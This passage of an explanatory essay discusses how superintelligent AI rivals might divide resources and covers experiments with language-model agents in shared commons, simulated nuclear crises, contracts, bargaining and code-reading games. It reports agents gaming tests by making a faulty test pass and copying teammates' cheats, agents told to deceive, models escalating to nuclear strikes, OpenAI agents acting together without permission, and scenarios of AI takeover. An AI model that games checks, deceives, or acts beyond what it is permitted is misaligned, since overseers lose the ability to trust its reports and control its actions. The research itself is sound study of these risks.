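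A commenter called this balance fragile, because systems that cared slightly less would let people die out, and systems that cared slightly more would share real power. Another pointed out that billionaires don't give a few dollars to everyone who asks, although they could easily afford to. Nesov replied that countless people might ask a billionaire for money, but there is only one humanity to save.

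A more serious problem is that Earth's materials may be worth far more to a system at the start of its expansion than later, when it owns many stars. Nesov accepts that a stingy system might scan people's minds and rebuild them later, or even let everyone die and recreate humanity from genetic data and internet archives. That could preserve a human future, but it would kill the people alive today.

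Rivalry makes this worse. Suppose two equal systems are racing to surround the Sun with solar collectors, and each doubles its industry every month. If one spends an extra month protecting Earth, it falls one doubling behind and ends up with a third of the sunlight instead of half. Without a rival, it would have given up less than a billionth of the Sun's output to protect Earth, but in the race it gives up a sixth. If the two had already made an unbreakable agreement to take equal shares, the delay would only set back its growth by a month. People therefore have a strong interest in a secure division before the race begins, even if they get only a small part of it.

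### Whether to pause once one actor leads

A temporary lead in AI might become permanent. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company could use its lead to claim resources in the Solar System, then outgrow all its rivals without using force. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests gaining time through limits on AI development, a temporary ban on settling space, and major treaties that lapse unless countries renew them.

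The case for pausing AI development becomes stronger once one country or coalition can stop everyone else from building more capable AI. Until then, a developer can argue that if it stops, somebody worse will continue. Pausing also requires less of the leader's AI systems. They would have to detect forbidden projects and keep the peace, which is a narrower task than designing a long series of increasingly capable successors that all have the right goals. The leader could announce in advance that development will resume after, say, a hundred years, which would give people time to decide what they want from it.

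Critics can reply that the pause would require a great deal of trust, because AI systems able to disarm nuclear powers and inspect every country would already be strong enough to take over. The leader might use the pause to entrench itself, and then find reasons to postpone the deadline. Suppose that continuing at once has a 20 per cent chance of disaster and a pause would reduce this to 10 per cent, but the pause might turn into a permanent tyranny as bad as the disaster. The pause is then worthwhile only if the chance of tyranny is below about 11 per cent.

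A delay would also harm people alive now if advanced AI could have cured their diseases. Nesov gives more weight to humanity's long future and suggests that waiting as long as a thousand years could be worthwhile. In that time, the expansion of the universe would put less than a millionth of the reachable galaxies out of range. Nesov replies to those who fear another catastrophe during the wait that humans would create almost all such dangers, and that a world able to enforce a pause on AI could probably control those too.

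If no actor leads, a pause in AI development depends on rivals that could each gain by breaking it. Nesov thinks the first AI systems that can do research without human help might enforce a pause themselves, since a superintelligence with the wrong goals would threaten them as well as people. A commenter thought this unlikely and expected such systems to speed up development, because they would not be particularly attached to their current values. If Nesov is right, a stalemate between early AI systems might hold for decades, each watching the others for signs of a more capable successor.

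## What experiments with present AI agents show

Nobody can yet test how superintelligences would share the world, but researchers have tested language models on small versions of some of the same problems. Each model acts as an agent, making a series of decisions on its own. In different experiments, agents fish from a shared lake, play the leaders of nuclear powers in crises, sign contracts and haggle over prices.

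These agents differ from superintelligent rivals in important ways. Experimenters give them their goals, usually in a few sentences of instructions, and the agents lose nothing of their own when they fail. Many run on the same model, or on models trained on similar text. They also know little about their opponents beyond what has happened in the game. A result is therefore better evidence about other AI systems if it holds across several models and wordings of the instructions, and many of these results don't.

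### Sharing a resource that can run out

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a resource, such as a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately choose how much to catch, then see one another's catches and discuss them. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fish die out.

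The group can safely catch 50 tons a month, or 10 tons per agent. If each agent takes 12 tons instead, the lake holds 80 tons at the start of the second month and 40 at the start of the third, when the agents empty it. Over a year, an agent can catch 120 tons if the group stays within the safe limit, compared with an average of 20 tons if the group empties the lake in the first month.

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models, most of which never kept a resource going for a full year. The best, GPT-4o, did so in 53 per cent of runs. Its success rate fell to 33 per cent when a newcomer that cared only about its own profit joined an established group of four. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21 per cent, and prompting them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did also helped. The researchers trace most failures to the agents' inability to work out the long-term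 effects of their actions, a weakness that a superintelligence is unlikely to share.

Later studies change the setting. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) measures the lasting damage that agents do to an energy store by overusing it. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that all GovSim agents have equal rights to the resource and describes a simulation in which one agent may seize whatever is left.

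In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let the five agents make laws. The agents wrote each law as a short computer program, tested it, and put it to a majority vote. Laws that passed took effect automatically and could limit catches, move savings between agents or expel a member. Each agent needed seven units of fish per round, and an agent that ran out of savings starved. Rehm tested eight models and ran each five times in every condition.

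When there were enough fish for everyone, lawmaking raised the share of runs in which nobody starved from 52.5 to 75 per cent. The evidence for this gain is weak, because the gain is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons Rehm made. In the harshest condition, the lake could eventually supply only 28 units per round, enough for four agents. Only one of the 40 lawmaking groups in that condition got through all twelve rounds without an agent starving.

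The agents often proposed expelling someone but rarely agreed to it. In the harshest condition, they drafted 118 expulsion laws whose previews named the victims. Agents voted for such a law 6 per cent of the time when it would expel them and 18 per cent of the time when it would spare them. Rehm then showed agents one expulsion law in different forms. They approved it on 8 per cent of ballots when the preview named a victim, and on 55 per cent when the expulsion would happen later and nobody knew who would be expelled.

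Wording mattered even more when agents voted on their own removal under severe scarcity. They approved it 34 per cent of the time with no added note, 91 per cent after a sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5 per cent after one about self-interest. Answers that vary this much are weak evidence of a settled attitude to sacrifice.

A reserve of 100 units, which the agents could share out by law, raised the number of groups that avoided starvation from one of 40 to eleven, and ten of those eleven kept all five members. Spare resources might also help superintelligent rivals get through a crisis. But such rivals could run on fewer chips instead of starving, and a member facing expulsion could fight, which Rehm's agents could not do.

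### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, each side announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The thirty possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

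In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Deterrence mostly failed, because after one side made a nuclear threat or strike, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. Eight of the thirty available actions involved giving something up, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of the eight that had a time limit. In the timed games, it escalated sharply when time was running out, often against opponents that had come to expect restraint. A declining state has a similar reason to gamble before its chances get worse. Payne cautions that the timed games also had different storylines, which may account for part of the difference.

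Payne also wrote scenarios about a rising power and a declining one. In every such game, the models argued for acting before the opportunity passed. However, the instructions stated that the opportunity might not come again, which weakens the result as evidence for the theory that shifts in power cause wars. The instructions also described one leader as unpredictable, so some of the erratic play may have been role-playing.

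Accidents made matters worse because the simulation sometimes replaced a side's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this was unintended. GPT-5.2 launched an all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident had escalated a less extreme choice.

Two copies of GPT-5.2 produced something like a stalemate. Their game lasted the full 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear threats, although one slowly lost territory. Two copies of Claude used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and one won by the seventh. But Payne ran each matchup only once, and in different scenarios, so the difference may not be due to the models.

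A much larger study suggests that a single game can prove little. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues gave eight models many versions of 151 multiple-choice scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. When asked the same question five times, models gave the same answer every time on only 43 per cent of these prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a strike far less often when prompted in Japanese than in English.

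Even a small chance of a nuclear strike at each decision adds up over a long game. The model most likely to choose a strike in the multiple-choice test did so 1.9 per cent of the time. Games in Payne's tournament averaged about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 1.9 per cent chance of a strike, 45 per cent of games would include at least one. That is still far below the 95 per cent in Payne's tournament, perhaps because opponents in a game provoke each other.

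Neither study can show how likely a superintelligence would be to attack. The models had nothing at stake, whereas a system that owned half of the world's hardware would lose some of it in a war. Each of Payne's games also ended with a winner, which gave the players little reason to settle. The games do suggest that tests of a rival could be misleading, because a model that shows restraint in dozens of situations may behave quite differently under a deadline.

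### Binding deals and readable code

Models cooperate much more when they can bind themselves. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, had six models play the prisoner's dilemma and three other games that also tempt players to betray each other. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points. They then added one of several arrangements:

- In repeated play, the same players met again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round.
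- With reputations, players changed partners and saw each new partner's record.
- With a mediator, players could let a program choose for them, and its choice depended on who else had done so.
- With contracts, players agreed on payments that depended on what each of them did.

The table shows how far the average score rose from universal betrayal (0 per cent) towards full cooperation (100 per cent). The last column gives results for a simulated population in which the more successful models become more common.

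| Arrangement | Six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 23% | Not measured |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% | Not measured |
| Repeated play | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

In theory, all of these arrangements could support full cooperation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, the chance of another round was 80 per cent, well above the 50 per cent needed for lasting cooperation. The models nevertheless fell short of full cooperation until selection removed the weaker players. Under contracts, they also shared the gains unevenly. A version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 114 per cent, more than it would have got from full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56 per cent.

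These results suggest that capable agents can reach a deal when promises are binding. But the experimenters enforced every contract, and no player could hide an action or overthrow the mediator. Two superintelligences would have to build that enforcement themselves, which is probably the hardest part, and the experiment did not test it.

Agents might instead trust each other because they can read each other's code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* gave models 239 short programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model answered correctly 88 per cent of the time when the programs' descriptive names were hidden, and 84 per cent when almost every name in the code was scrambled. This accuracy is impressive but not high enough for disarmament. If a system had an independent 88 per cent chance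 of judging each program correctly, it would get ten in a row right only 28 per cent of the time.

In a further test, agents that all ran on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play games for them. Over ten rounds, they read their opponents' programs and revised their own. Agents instructed to deceive where this helped did not do much better than their opponents. When more successful types of agent became more common, the outcome depended on the game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of either cooperative or deceptive agents could last. In a game about collecting coins, agents that simply maximised their own score took over.

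Proof offers more certainty than a model's judgement. Duclaux and colleagues used computer-checked proofs to establish how every pair of the eight programs in their study would play. They wrote some of the proofs by hand, and an AI agent produced the others. But these programs, like FairBot, follow simple rules, which a large neural network does not.

### Bargaining over a division

In a standard bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a fixed sum, and delay makes the money worth less to them. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) sets up such a game for language models. Suppose money one round later is worth a fraction δ_A of its present value to A and δ_B to B. If the game can go on for ever and A makes the first offer, theory gives A the share

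(1 − δ_B) / (1 − δ_A δ_B).

If both fractions are 0.9, A gets 53 per cent. If B's is only 0.8 and A's is still 0.9, A gets 71 per cent, because B loses more by waiting.

Language models readily reach agreements, but these often yield less combined gain than they could. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) had models negotiate as buyers and sellers in 160 tasks. 21 per cent of Claude's deals and 14.5 per cent of GPT-5.4's came within 5 per cent of the greatest possible combined gain. For both models, only about 8 per cent of deals were both this efficient and fair, which for a fully efficient deal means splitting the gain no more unevenly than about 72 to 28.

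Hidden information makes bargaining harder, as in Fearon's theory of war. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) has models bargain with private information and compares them to ideal players, who would settle within two rounds whenever a deal could benefit both sides. More capable models captured more of the available gains and were better at avoiding contracts that left them worse off than no deal.

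If that trend continued, superintelligences would waste less in negotiation than present models do. But it is weak evidence about whether they would stay at peace, because a player that rejects a deal in these games can only go without one. A superintelligence could attack instead, so its demands would depend on its chance of winning.

### How cheating spreads through a population

Whether agents follow a rule may depend on what they see other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six frontier models. Agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. Their instructions were not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing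 code that returned the wrong answer the test required.

Some agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' code, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if it had not. The table gives results from several experiments for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used for four fifths of the agents.

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
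| Only honest work in the team's record | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that was accepted until an audit reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
| A cheat with no label, with the same warning | 20% |

Some agents also cheated without an example to follow. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 per cent of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not shown the sentence.

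The cheating carried over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference almost disappeared.

Vaid then built twelve networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent saw the work of six neighbours, and none of it was labelled "accepted". On the first problem, the share that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds, but stayed at 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings. Overall, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

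Results varied widely by model. All the OpenAI models and two small open models cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This pattern may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

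Vaid's main explanation is that the agents treated an accepted cheat as permission to cheat. They knew the written rule, but they learned from the record what the system tolerated. They also learned from cheats how to pass a test that honest code always failed, which helps explain why many copied cheats the reviewer had rejected. If permission matters most, a federation of AI systems should punish the first breach of its rules quickly and visibly. If learning the method matters most, it should also keep the details of the breach secret.

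Vaid did not test rivalry over resources, because the agents were teammates and one agent's cheating took nothing from another. A superintelligence that broke a treaty would harm its rivals, giving them a reason to resist as well as an example to copy. Most of the agents were also copies of one model, so they may have influenced one another more easily than systems with different goals would.

Such group behaviour is not confined to experiments: according to Hindustan Times, a group of OpenAI's agents acted together without permission in 2026.

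### Whether training alone makes poor partners

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, blame poor cooperation on the way developers train AI. Models learn from text, measures of success and tests that do not change in response to what the model does. But people and other AI systems that use a model or compete with it adapt their behaviour to it. A system that treats the world as fixed will exploit old patterns, and the harder it exploits them, the faster others will abandon them.

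In the game of chicken described earlier, for example, daring scores 5 if the rival swerves and −9 if it doesn't, while swerving scores 3 if the rival also swerves and 1 if it doesn't. Suppose a system has learned from past records that its rival swerves 90 per cent of the time. Daring then has an expected score of 3.6 and swerving 2.8, so the system always dares. If the rival responds to its losses by swerving only half the time, the expected score falls to −2 for daring and 2 for swerving.

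Some of the experiments fit this argument. Recent models nearly always betrayed one another in single-round games, and GPT-5.2's opponents in the nuclear crises relied on a pattern of restraint until it ended. But the same models did much better with contracts or a mediator, without any new training. The program-writing agents also adapted to each other, with about nine-tenths of their later programs reacting to the opponent's previous one. The success of contracts fits Trivedi and colleagues' view that developers should design institutions along with AI systems, but it also suggests that good institutions may make up for much of what isolated training leaves out.

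The argument is also weaker for a system that knows its rivals will adapt. Trivedi and colleagues describe an extreme case, a superintelligence that can predict everything except how others will respond to it. A real superintelligence might learn to predict those responses too, and two that could read each other's code would find this easier. Even then, each might use its predictions to get a larger share instead of a fairer deal.

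None of these experiments isolates the effect of training. Researchers could do so by training one model alone and an otherwise identical model among partners that adapt to it, then comparing how each divides a resource with a rival.
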